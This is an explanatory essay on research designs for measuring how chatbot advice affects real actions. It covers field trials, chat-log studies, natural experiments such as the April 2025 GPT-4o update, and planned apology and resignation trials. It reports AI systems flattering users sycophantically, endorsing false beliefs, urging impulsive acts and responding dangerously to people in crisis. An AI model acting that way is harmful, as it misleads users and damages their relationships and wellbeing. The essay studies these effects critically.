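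The electricity result relies on readings that students looked up from the university's meters and bills and typed into the chatbot every day. A student who had received advice on saving energy might have been tempted to enter a falsely low number, so these readings are less secure than data taken straight from the meters. The researchers found inconsistencies in fewer than 1% of the electricity entries they could check. In a pilot study, typed entries showed no systematic difference from screenshots, and the researchers then stopped collecting screenshots. The students also didn't know that other groups were getting different messages. Widespread cheating in one group is therefore unlikely, but data taken directly from the university would have ruled it out.

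The electricity result also calls for caution because it covers only 169 of the 233 students. The researchers excluded anyone with more than 40% of their daily entries missing or invalid. They did so without knowing which group each student was in, and they excluded similar shares of each group. The result also held up in a check for selective dropout. Even so, a trial of this size can easily overestimate an effect. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding extra information to feedback saved a further 6 to 14 percentage points, so a saving of 18 points would be unusually large.

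Running the model also cost about $8 per student at the time and saved about $2 in utility bills, although such models have since become much cheaper to run.

### How the two trials differ

| | Reddit | Beijing dormitories |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One short conversation | A message every week for five weeks |
| Feedback | None after the conversation | Weekly report on the student's own use |
| Advice | General tips, such as asking questions and listening | Specific actions suited to the student's routine |
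| What people had to do | Hold back when provoked | Switch something off or take a shorter shower |
| Control group | No conversation | The same weekly report without the advice |

Reminders and feedback alone might not have been enough for the Reddit users. In Beijing, students in all three groups got a weekly message and saw their own figures, so neither of these can by itself explain why the advice group saved more electricity. That group differed in the content of the advice it received. The advice may have worked only because it came every week and responded to new readings, but the trial can't show this because the researchers tested the whole package at once.

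The difficulty of the act may matter too. A student can turn off a light without giving up much, and some savings need only one decision, whereas a Reddit user has to resist every new provocation. In the dormitory trial, the same advice seemed to work less well for hot showers, which people enjoy and may find harder to cut back on, than for electricity. But the hot-water estimate is so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

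The students had also volunteered for a paid study of their energy and water use, while the Reddit users had just broken a rule and got nothing for taking part. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 models, which are newer than those in the Reddit trial. With only two trials to compare, any of these differences, or several together, could explain the different results. A trial on Reddit could test some of these differences by randomly assigning people to one conversation or to weekly ones, with or without a report on the tone of their recent comments.

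### When a language model is added to a tool that already works

A trial of a diet chatbot shows that a language model may add nothing, even with weeks of contact and feedback. In *When LLMs Can’t Help* (2025), Li, Balloccu and colleagues, who are not the Beijing team, followed 81 people for seven weeks in 2024. All logged their meals in an app and used a chatbot that summarised their food diary. For 26 people, the chatbot used fixed templates. For 27, a language model reworded its messages, and for the other 28 the model also offered counselling about problems such as eating under stress.

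In a comparison the researchers ran before the trial, other people preferred the reworded messages to the templates about 65% of the time. But the trial found no clear difference in what participants ate. Over the seven weeks, the counselling group's calorie intake moved 3.3 percentage points closer to its target, compared with 0.6 points for the template group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, only one was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Participants' moods didn't clearly differ between the groups either.

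The researchers conclude that such models can't effectively improve people's diets, but the trial was too small to support that. With fewer than 30 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large (a *d* of almost 0.8). Participants also reported their own meals. The counselling was weak too, because it came from a small model, Llama 3 8B, which gave generic advice and could not use the person's food diary, even though the chatbot that delivered the advice had access to it. The Beijing model, by contrast, based its suggestions on each student's records.

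The template group also had a tool that may have helped them, which would make that group hard to outperform. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 19 trials in which exercise chatbots from before the era of language models added an average of 735 steps a day.

Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, made a similar comparison with an exercise app and measured activity using phones and wearable devices. They randomly assigned 54 people to use the app for four weeks with or without a language-model coach. People with the coach reported enjoying exercise more and believing more strongly that their activity was good for them. Both groups became more active than before the study, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, but the group with the coach showed no advantage. The researchers acknowledge that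 the study was probably too small to detect a modest difference.

In interviews, participants mostly credited the app's weekly plans, its reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as they exercised. They seldom named the coach as the most useful feature, though some valued being able to ask it to move a session when it rained. The researchers think the change in attitudes may help people stay active in the long run, but their four-week study could not test this.

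## What can chat logs show when no experiment is possible?

In one week of conversations with Claude, about one in 5,600 contained signs that the user had acted on what the chatbot said, against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found these cases by using AI models to sort through 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Such cases would be hard to find in a trial because they are rare and researchers can't set out to cause them. But chat logs don't show when someone acted and never mentioned it in the chat.

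### How the researchers identified users who had acted

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. A small model first filtered out conversations where these outcomes were very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". Where the risk was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

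The model found actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018% of conversations (about 270). These users had typically sent AI-drafted messages to a partner, an ex or a relative, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The model found users who had adopted a false belief in 0.048% (about 720). Some had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or sent confrontational messages, and most still believed what the AI had endorsed.

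A user who writes "I sent it" is reporting their own behaviour without being asked. No survey question prompted the action, and the user has no researcher to please. But nobody can check whether the user is telling the truth, exaggerating or playing a role.

These figures also don't measure the share of people who follow an AI's advice. If Ruth sends her sister an apology that Claude wrote and is glad she did, the study doesn't count her.

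The researchers think the true rates of harm are probably higher, because many people never return to the chat to express regret and others don't realise that anything went wrong. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the cases being counted are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms could make the estimate too high. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.018%. The published interval (0.016% to 0.021%) covers only sampling error, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise.

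The study gives another reason to distrust ratings given in the chat. Users can't mark a conversation down for misleading them if they don't know it did. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those in which the user had adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, while those with signs of a regretted action got a much lower share.

### What is missing from a log

Suppose 1,000 people send a message that a chatbot drafted, and 100 of them regret it. If one in 20 of those 100 goes back to the same chat to say so, the log contains five cases. If one in five does, it contains 20, although the number of people with regrets is the same. A difference in recorded regret between two chatbots, or between two years, may therefore show only that one group of users was more likely to report it.

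Trends in chat logs are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that signs of risk became more common, especially after May 2025. They suggest that people may have become more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or that different people had started to leave ratings. They also examined each conversation separately, so if Ruth got advice about her sister on Thursday and later opened a new chat to report that her sister had replied, the study could not connect the two.

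Anthropic's study of personal guidance has the same limits. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000, one per user, and found roughly 38,000 requests for guidance. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. The 25% amounts to about 1,100 conversations in which Claude too readily agreed with someone's account of a partner, friend or relative.

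Anthropic used the findings to train newer models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when asked about relationships. Whether users' behaviour also changed is unknown. Anthropic says it could interview people after they receive guidance.

Chat logs give only hints of what users would have done without the AI. Some people told Claude they were using it because they could not find or afford a professional, so without it they may have had no advice.

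Researchers can learn what people would do without AI by paying them to stop using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for one day or two weeks, and reports that the longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. The experiment is better evidence about everyday use than any log, but it can't isolate the effect of personal advice. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and participants gave up AI for work as well. Participants also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depended on AI most.

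### Conversations that users donate

Researchers outside AI companies can ask users for their chat histories and survey the same people. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada, who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations about mental health (5.7%, against 3.1% for the rest) and about problems with other people (4.4% against 2.2%). They also had a larger share between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%).

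The survey adds information that the company's logs lack, but it doesn't show how the conversations affected people. People may talk to ChatGPT at night because they are depressed, or feel worse because they stay up talking to it, or losing a job may lead to both. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the chat histories went back much further, and nobody had measured the same people's symptoms earlier. Sehgal and colleagues say they can't infer whether ChatGPT affected symptoms, or whether people used it instead of human support or alongside it.

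The histories also predicted depression poorly. Given one person above the symptom threshold and one below, the best model based on their language would pick out the one above it 59% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. About a third of the people it flagged were above the threshold, compared with a quarter of the whole sample, so a company that used it to find depressed users would mostly flag the wrong people.

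People who hand over their conversations may be unusual. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 425 people who donated their ChatGPT histories reported using it about as often as 342 who did not donate. This suggests that donors are typical in how much they use ChatGPT, but they may still differ in what they use it for, since someone with an embarrassing history has more reason to refuse. The same study found that 76.5% of eligible donors also used another chatbot more than once a month. If someone asks ChatGPT whether to resign and then tells Gemini about the resignation, their ChatGPT history will make it look as if they never resigned.

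### Four weeks with a mental-health chatbot

A company can also survey its users before and after they use a product. Ash is a mental-health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 people who started using Ash in the first half of 2026. All of them answered a short survey in the app when they started and again four weeks later.

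| Measure | Start | Week 4 | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality (0 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |

The last row is self-reported behaviour and amounts to one extra day out a week for every four people. All four changes are too large to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Ash caused any of the changes.

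People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel unusually bad, and most bad spells ease. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it could explain the whole gain in life satisfaction. The first scores explained 28% of the variation in the later ones, a correlation of about 0.53. Suppose people like these normally average 6 out of 10 but signed up during a bad spell, at 4.96. With that correlation, only about half of the gap would remain four weeks later, so the average would rise to about 5.45 even if Ash did nothing. The actual average was 5.46. The normal level of 6 is invented, and if the true level were lower, regression to the mean would explain less of the gain.

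The study also includes only people who stayed long enough to answer the second survey, and the paper doesn't report how many answered only the first. People who found Ash useless had little reason to stay. Participants used it on an average of 18 days out of 28, compared with 12 for a random sample of people who were still using it in the fourth week. The season may have helped too, because leaving the house gets easier between January and June in much of the northern hemisphere.

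Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Two of the four researchers worked for Slingshot, and the other two had received money from it. The team also found that people who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, and suggests that encouraging people to return regularly may help them. But people who are recovering may have more energy to open an app, so the improvement could have caused the use. Slingshot could test the suggestion by sending reminders to a random half of new users.

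The lack of a comparison group also weakens the study's reassuring finding about safety. After four weeks, users were no more likely than at the start to believe that they had special abilities, a sign of the inflated self-image that flattering chatbots might encourage. But if that belief normally fades as people recover, Ash could have kept it from fading.

A longer study doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured chatbot use and human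 company in the same survey, so the loss of company may have come first.

### When a company changes the product for some people first

Sometimes researchers can use a *natural experiment*, in which an event that neither they nor the users control determines who gets the AI and when. A ban, an outage or a staggered release can create a comparison group this way. Researchers then treat the timing as if it were random, and have to show why that is reasonable.

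*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied a staggered release. In 2023, the petition website Change.org gave users in the US, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafted petitions, and Australians got it 11 weeks later. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and compared how results changed in the three countries with how they changed in Australia (a *difference-in-differences* analysis). For example, if the share of petitions that attracted a comment fell from 35% to 31% in the countries with the tool, and from 35% to 33.5% in Australia, the estimated effect would be a fall of 2.5 percentage points (4 minus 1.5).

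The tool made the typical petition about 50% longer, and independent raters thought that petitions written when it was available were better written and more persuasive. But the share that got a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3), and the share that reached ten signatures didn't improve either. As in the experiments where the AI spoke directly to potential signers, judging the text alone would have given the wrong idea of how people would act.

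The method assumes that the four countries would have continued to change in parallel without the tool. Corpus and colleagues checked that the countries had done so for more than a year beforehand, and got similar results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison. They measured the effect of having access to the tool rather than of using it, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

Withdrawing an AI can work in the same way. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that Italian programmers on the website GitHub became less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban. A ban or an outage today would probably have a smaller effect, because most users could switch to another chatbot. A study of personal advice would then be comparing two chatbots rather than comparing a chatbot with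 nothing.

When everyone gets a product on the same day, researchers can only compare the periods before and after, so an ordinary trend can look like an effect of the product. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) repeated its analysis for 66 dates on which nothing had been launched. One measure fell at all 66, so its fall at ChatGPT's launch was not evidence of an effect.

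### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally created what looks like a good natural experiment on sycophancy. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

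Suppose Ruth had asked ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April about her quarrel, and another woman had asked about a similar one a week earlier. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, so neither could have timed her question to get the more flattering version. If people who asked on the weekend of 26 April later apologised less often than people who asked on the weekends before and after, the update would be a plausible cause.

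The design has several weaknesses. ChatGPT users everywhere got the update within two days, so no country went without it long enough to serve as a comparison group. Many people noticed the flattery and complained, and some may have stopped trusting ChatGPT's advice or using it at all. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so sycophancy was not the only difference.

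The biggest difficulty is finding enough people whose later actions researchers know. If the 187,093 conversations donated to Sehgal and colleagues were spread evenly over two years, about 770 would fall within any three-day period, and only about 20 of those would concern problems with other people. OpenAI has far more conversations, but it would still have to find out what the users did afterwards.

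OpenAI had a better comparison before the release, when it tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which normally assigns people to versions at random. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. The first two are in-chat reactions, and the third is observed behaviour, but only inside the product. The users seemed to like the new version, which was one reason OpenAI released it. OpenAI later said the test lacked the signals needed to detect sycophancy.

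Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update links it to anything users later did in their lives. Research on other changes to ChatGPT has the same gap. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit users' opinions of ChatGPT before and after new models came out, which shows how people felt about the product but not whether they treated anyone differently.

A second opportunity came that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users had grown attached to the old model, and after complaints OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. For a time, only they could use GPT-4o. Paying and non-paying users differ in many ways, but researchers could compare how each group's behaviour changed, as Corpus and colleagues did with countries.

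### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

Some of the outcomes that worry people most, such as suicide or a psychotic breakdown, are too rare for the trials described so far to detect. Most of what the public knows about them comes from individual cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on usable logs from 19 people, obtained mostly through a survey for those who felt a chatbot had harmed them and through a support group. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the other cases and confirmed that events described in the chats had happened.

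In a case like this, the log shows what the chatbot wrote, and its timestamps show whether the user's delusion or plan came before or after the chatbot encouraged it. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a chatbot can respond dangerously to someone in crisis. Lawsuits can add evidence that researchers couldn't otherwise get, because a court can order a company to hand over logs and internal documents. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and if the parties settle, no court decides whether the allegations are true. Even a verdict concerns one person and applies a legal standard of responsibility rather than a scientific test of cause.

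Neither source can show how common such harm is, because both include people only if something went badly wrong and they or their families blamed the chatbot. Both leave out cases that nobody connected with a chatbot, as well as people whom a chatbot talked out of harming themselves, since they have no reason to sue.

A large number of cases doesn't prove that chatbots raise the risk of suicide either. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 500 million users, that would be about 50,000 deaths a year, or nearly 1,000 a week. Many of those people would have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died, some about how they felt. Researchers could investigate whether the chatbot made a difference with a *case-control study*, which would compare the conversations of users who died by suicide with those of similar users who did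 not. They would need a company's logs matched to death records, and a plan for what to do if they found a living user in danger.

### Who can get the data

The companies have by far the most complete logs and decide what to study and publish, but even they can't always look far back. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study the trend over a year. Outsiders can't check the results against the original chats, although the team published its grading instructions for others to use elsewhere.

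Outside researchers mostly depend on users to donate their conversations. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and the 300 ChatGPT users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to get their conversations and donate them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and academics can apply to use part of the collection. They must agree not to identify anyone, because several years of conversations can reveal who someone is even without a name. WildChat, a collection of chats that researchers often use, carries less of this risk because it consists of single sessions from anonymous users. But this also means researchers can't use it to see whether a person came back and reported what they had done.

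Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines without relying on users or a company's goodwill. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, including serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Even a popular chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or a part of it, such as its search function, and a request could then cover only the designated service. For the GPT-4o update, the most valuable record would be the list of who was in OpenAI's A/B test and which version they got, because researchers could then ask both groups what they had done since.

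## How could a study measure an apology or a resignation?

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) surveyed people who couldn't decide whether to quit their job, two months after a coin toss. Those whose toss came up "quit" were about 6 percentage points more likely to report quitting than those whose toss came up "stay". The experiment didn't involve AI, but it is a good model for testing an AI's advice on acts that are hard to observe. Apologies and resignations leave few records that researchers can get, and most people will do either at most once during a study. Both also depend on other people. Ruth may put off her apology because her sister won't see her, and a worker may not resign until another employer makes an offer.

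### Letting a coin decide

In January 2013, the economist Steven Levitt opened a website where undecided people could toss a coin, and he collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Visitors picked a question from a list, such as whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) or end a relationship (1,686 tosses). The website showed each person a random result and urged them to follow it, either by making the change within two months or by not making it for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them after two months and again after six.

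The table's first two columns of results compare people whose toss favoured a change with people whose toss didn't. The last two give estimates of how making the change affected happiness, which people rated from 1 to 10. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Decision | Effect of the toss on reported change, 2 months | Same, 6 months | Effect of the change on happiness, 2 months | Same, 6 months |
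|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | +5.9 points (1.6 to 10.2) | +7.0 (0.9 to 13.1) | +0.9 (−2.6 to 4.4) | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| End a relationship | +16.7 points (10.8 to 22.6) | +15.7 (7.9 to 23.5) | +0.6 (−1.0 to 2.2) | +2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) |
| All important decisions | +11.1 points (8.7 to 13.5) | +11.2 (7.9 to 14.5) | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.5) | +2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |

The toss had about three times as much effect on less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet. It also affected people who had said they were certain to make the change. Across all the decisions, about 80% of them made it within two months if the coin came up for it, but fewer than half did if the coin came up against it.

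Before the toss, the website also showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about their decision. For example, some people thinking of quitting their jobs read that job openings had risen by nearly 70% since 2009, while others read about the happiness of the unemployed. Levitt found that which fact people read made no significant difference to what they did.

### What friends and relatives reported

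About 30% of participants named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey. On important decisions, participants and their friends agreed about 90% of the time on what the participant had done. After two months, 61% of the participants in this comparison said they had followed the coin, while their friends' answers implied 57%. After six months, the friends' figure was slightly higher. So participants don't seem to have lied much about following the coin, although a friend may know only what the participant told them.

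The friends' answers also showed a difference in attrition. Of the people whose friends said they had followed the coin, 86% answered the two-month survey, compared with 81% of those whose friends said they had not. Levitt estimates that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the apparent effect on important decisions at two months and 25% to 30% at six months. Without it, the 11-point effect would be about 9 points at two months and 8 at six.

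### Can quitting make people that much happier?

The estimate that quitting raised happiness by 5.2 points out of 10 is hard to believe. *Randomised experiment*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares it to moving from one of the unhappiest countries in the world to one of the happiest. The article praises the design but notes that Levitt tested many decisions and that the largest results are the most likely to be flukes. Of the 20 decisions he reports separately, only quitting and breaking up had a detectable effect on happiness at six months, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The effect at two months was also close to zero, which could be because a new job or a single life takes time to get used to, or because the later result was luck.

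The 5.2 points are calculated the same way as the effect among users in the hospital trial. People whose toss came up "quit" were about 0.36 points happier on average than people whose toss came up "stay". Dividing that difference by the 7 extra people in every hundred who quit gives 5.2. This is valid only if the toss affected happiness solely by changing whether people quit. If seeing "quit" had itself made everyone who saw it 0.1 points happier, perhaps by making them feel free to leave, the estimate would fall to about 3.8.

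The sample was also unusual, as participants tended to be young, educated men who had heard of the study through *Freakonomics* or related media. Some may have followed the coin to please Levitt, so he considers the coin's measured effect on decisions an upper limit. The happiness result applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, so it is no reason to advise contented workers to quit.

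### Why the design suits the study of advice

Researchers can't make a random half of their participants resign. Levitt solved this by randomising the recommendation and leaving the decision to the participant. He also recruited people who were already facing the decision, surveyed them more than once, checked their answers with someone else and asked how things had turned out. A trial of AI advice could use all of these methods.

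A chatbot's advice, unlike the result of a coin toss, depends partly on what the user writes, so researchers would need to randomise the chatbot's instructions, as Cheng and colleagues did. They could also assign some participants to a coin toss instead. If a chatbot that argued for quitting led no more people to quit than a coin toss that came up "quit", its arguments would have added nothing to the bare recommendation.

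### Designing an apology trial

Suppose a research team wants to know whether an affirming chatbot makes people like Ruth less likely to apologise. The team first needs participants whose quarrel isn't over. When screening people, it could ask whether they are on bad terms with someone now, have already apologised, and expect to be in contact with that person within a month. It should exclude anyone whom contact could put in danger. *ASIDE* (2026), a study in which couples looked back at an argument they'd had by text, excluded relationships with partner violence for this reason.

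Ruth then describes the quarrel in writing. The team waits until she has finished before randomly assigning her to an affirming, neutral or critical chatbot, or to no chatbot, so the assignment can't influence her description.

A study should ask few questions before the chat, because a long interview about a quarrel could itself prompt an apology. Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2006), in *Victim Evaluations of Face-to-Face Restorative Justice Conferences*, avoided interviewing crime victims before they met the offender, fearing that the interview would change how victims reacted to the meeting.

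The team also has to define an apology before it sees any results. *Direct and indirect associations among mothers’ invalidating childhood environment, emotion regulation difficulties*, a study of how mothers apologise to their children, checked for six elements: regret, admitting the act was wrong, recognising the other person's feelings, promising to do better, offering to make amends, and explaining what happened. Requiring all six would exclude many real apologies, so the team could require only the first two, in a statement addressed to the other person about something the participant did. "I'm sorry I called you selfish, that was unfair" would count, but "I'm sorry you feel that way" would not. Participants would report their words as closely as they can remember, and raters who don't know which chatbot each person used would apply the definition.

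To limit memory errors, *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of AI help during couples' arguments, had participants fill in a questionnaire on the day of each real conflict for four weeks. But each questionnaire would remind Ruth that she hasn't apologised. A reasonable compromise is to survey people after 3, 14, 30 and 90 days, but send a random half of each group only the last two surveys. Comparing the two halves would show whether the questions themselves prompt apologies.

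A follow-up like this could also test whether an affirming chatbot reduces apologies by making people feel they have already talked enough about the problem. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 592 people, those who discussed a personal situation with an affirming AI felt this more strongly than those who used a neutral one (*d* = 0.26). If Ruth feels that way, she may see less need to talk to her sister.

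### Asking the person who received the apology

Ruth's sister is the best witness to the apology, and researchers have relied on such witnesses before. *Effects of face-to-face restorative justice on victims of crime* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2005) reports four randomised trials in Canberra and London that compared the usual court process with a meeting between victim and offender, held either in addition to court or instead of it. The researchers asked roughly 450 victims whether the offender had apologised and whether the apology was sincere.

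Victims assigned to a meeting with the offender were far more likely to report receiving an apology, and to report a sincere one. According to IIRP, an institute for restorative justice and similar practices, 86% of victims who attended a meeting in the Canberra study received an apology, compared with 16% in cases that went to court. These percentages overstate the effect of offering a meeting, because between 16% and 28% of the interviewed Canberra victims assigned to a meeting never had one. Much of the effect also came from giving offenders a chance to apologize, since victims in the court group rarely saw the offender. An apology trial should record whether the two people had contact, because a chatbot could raise the number of apologies just by getting them to meet.

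Another advantage of the sister's answers is that her errors should be about equally common in every group, provided she doesn't know whether Ruth used a chatbot or which one. But a question such as "Has Ruth apologised to you yet?" could restart the quarrel or put pressure on Ruth. The team could instead ask both sisters the same short list of questions about visits, arguments, favours and apologies in the past month. *Daily Sleep Quality and Support in Romantic Relationships* shows that two-sided surveys are practical, at least with couples who have agreed to take part. Both partners separately received a questionnaire at 6 p.m. each day for 14 days and had until midnight to answer.

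Many people in a quarrel won't want researchers to contact the other person, who must also consent. Levitt got a friend's report for only about 14% of coin tosses, and the other person in a quarrel may be less willing to answer than a friend. At the same rate, a trial of 1,840 people would get about 250 reports from the other person. That is enough to estimate how often participants' own reports are wrong, but far too few to compare apology rates between groups.

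Participants could also share the message in which they apologised, with the other person's details removed. A message shows the exact words and the date, so raters can judge the apology themselves. But apologies made in person or by phone leave no message, and a chatbot that offers to draft a text may lead people to write apologies they would otherwise have spoken. Counting only messages would make that chatbot look more effective than it is. The team should count every reported apology in the main result and check that count against the messages and the other person's answers.

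### Finding out whether someone resigned

A resignation is easier to define than an apology, and the end of a job usually leaves some record. Each of the main sources for these records has different gaps.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | When an employer stopped paying someone | Whether the person resigned or lost the job; notice that someone has given but not finished working |
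| Professional profiles | A new employer and an approximate start date | People with no profile, late updates, and people who left without a new job |
| Self-report | When and why someone gave notice | People who don't answer, and those who describe a dismissal as their own choice |

Tax authority payroll data would be the best source on resignations for a large trial because they cover most employers and don't depend on survey responses. Counting dismissals as resignations would make the result less precise, but dismissals should be about equally common in every group unless the chatbot also affects how people behave at work. One company's own records are easier to get and may give the reason for leaving, but participants would have to trust that their employer couldn't find out who had asked an AI about quitting.

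Professional profiles are easy to check, but they are risky as the main outcome because a chatbot that gives career advice will often tell people to update their profiles. Researchers would then find more job changes in the chatbot group even if both groups had changed jobs equally often.

Self-report is the only one of the three that can capture a resignation on the day someone hands it in. Researchers could ask people when they gave notice and why, then check a random sample of answers against resignation letters or final payslips. If they also have payroll data, they can use it to track people who stopped answering.

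### How many people the trials would need

A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them, both as fractions (*d* is not the standardised effect size). The multiplier of 16 is chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If 20% of one group and 15% of the other apologise, *p* is 0.175 and *d* is 0.05, so the trial needs about 920 people per group. If 2.5% of one group and 2% of the other resign, it needs about 14,000 per group. Rare acts need large trials mainly because the differences between groups are small.

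Trials that measure feelings can be much smaller than trials that measure acts such as resigning, because everyone has a distress score that can rise or fall a little, while a person either resigns or doesn't. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) aimed to recruit 220 people in total to test whether one chatbot session reduced distress a week later.

A study needs many more participants if people ignore the AI. Suppose only 17% of those offered it use it, as in the Chinese hospital trial. If it raises their chance of apologising by 5 percentage points and the offer has no effect on the rest, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.85 points. The study then needs roughly 35 times as many participants (1/0.17²) as it would if everyone used the AI.

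| Outcome | Per group if everyone uses the AI | Per group if 17% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, 20% v 15% among users | about 920 | about 32,000 |
| Resignation, 2.5% v 2% among users | about 14,000 | about 490,000 |

(The exact figures in the last column are about a tenth lower, because the average rate falls too.)

Researchers can address this problem by randomising people after they have agreed to chat, as in the apology trial above. Nearly everyone then uses the AI they were assigned, but the result no longer shows what would happen if a company or health service offered the AI to everybody.

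Recruiting undecided people helps as well. Suppose 30% of people who are torn about their job would resign within two months anyway, and a chatbot's advice has the same 5.9-point effect as Levitt's coin. A trial would then need only about 1,000 people per group. The 30% is invented, but the example shows why researchers should advertise for people who are thinking of quitting instead of enrolling workers in general.

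### When to ask, and who stops answering

The two- or three-week interval that Luettgau and colleagues used may be long enough for many apologies but is too short for most resignations. In Levitt's experiment, the coin toss covered the first two months and affected only changes that people made in that time.

A longer follow-up can make an effect harder to detect, because over a year many people resign for reasons unrelated to the chat. If the resignation rates in the two groups rise from 2.5% and 2% to 10.5% and 10%, the difference is still half a point, but the number of people needed per group rises from 14,000 to about 59,000. Some people will also have resigned sooner because of the advice, and the control group may later catch up. Across all decisions, the effect of Levitt's coin was slightly smaller at six months than at two, which he takes as a sign that the coin brought forward some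 changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers should therefore choose the main follow-up date in advance and record when each person acted, so that they can tell a resignation that came earlier from one that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Attrition could create a false effect in the apology trial if people who follow the advice are more likely to answer the survey. Suppose 17.5% of people apologise whether a chatbot urges them to or discourages them, so the advice has no effect. If people answer the survey at the rates in Levitt's study, 86% for those who followed the advice and 81% for those who didn't, the reported apology rates will be 18.4% among those urged to apologise and 16.7% among those discouraged. That 1.7-point gap is a third of the difference the trial is designed to detect.

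Paying everyone the same amount to answer, whatever they did, may reduce the problem. Asking a second person what the participant did also helps. Among participants who had named a friend, 77% answered Levitt's survey themselves, and including the friends' surveys raised the share with at least one report to 84%.

### Did it turn out well?

A trial that counted only apologies and resignations would give the best score to a chatbot that told everyone to apologise or quit, even though neither is always the right choice. Ruth may have done nothing wrong, or her sister may use the apology against her. Resigning may free one person from a bully but leave another unable to pay the rent.

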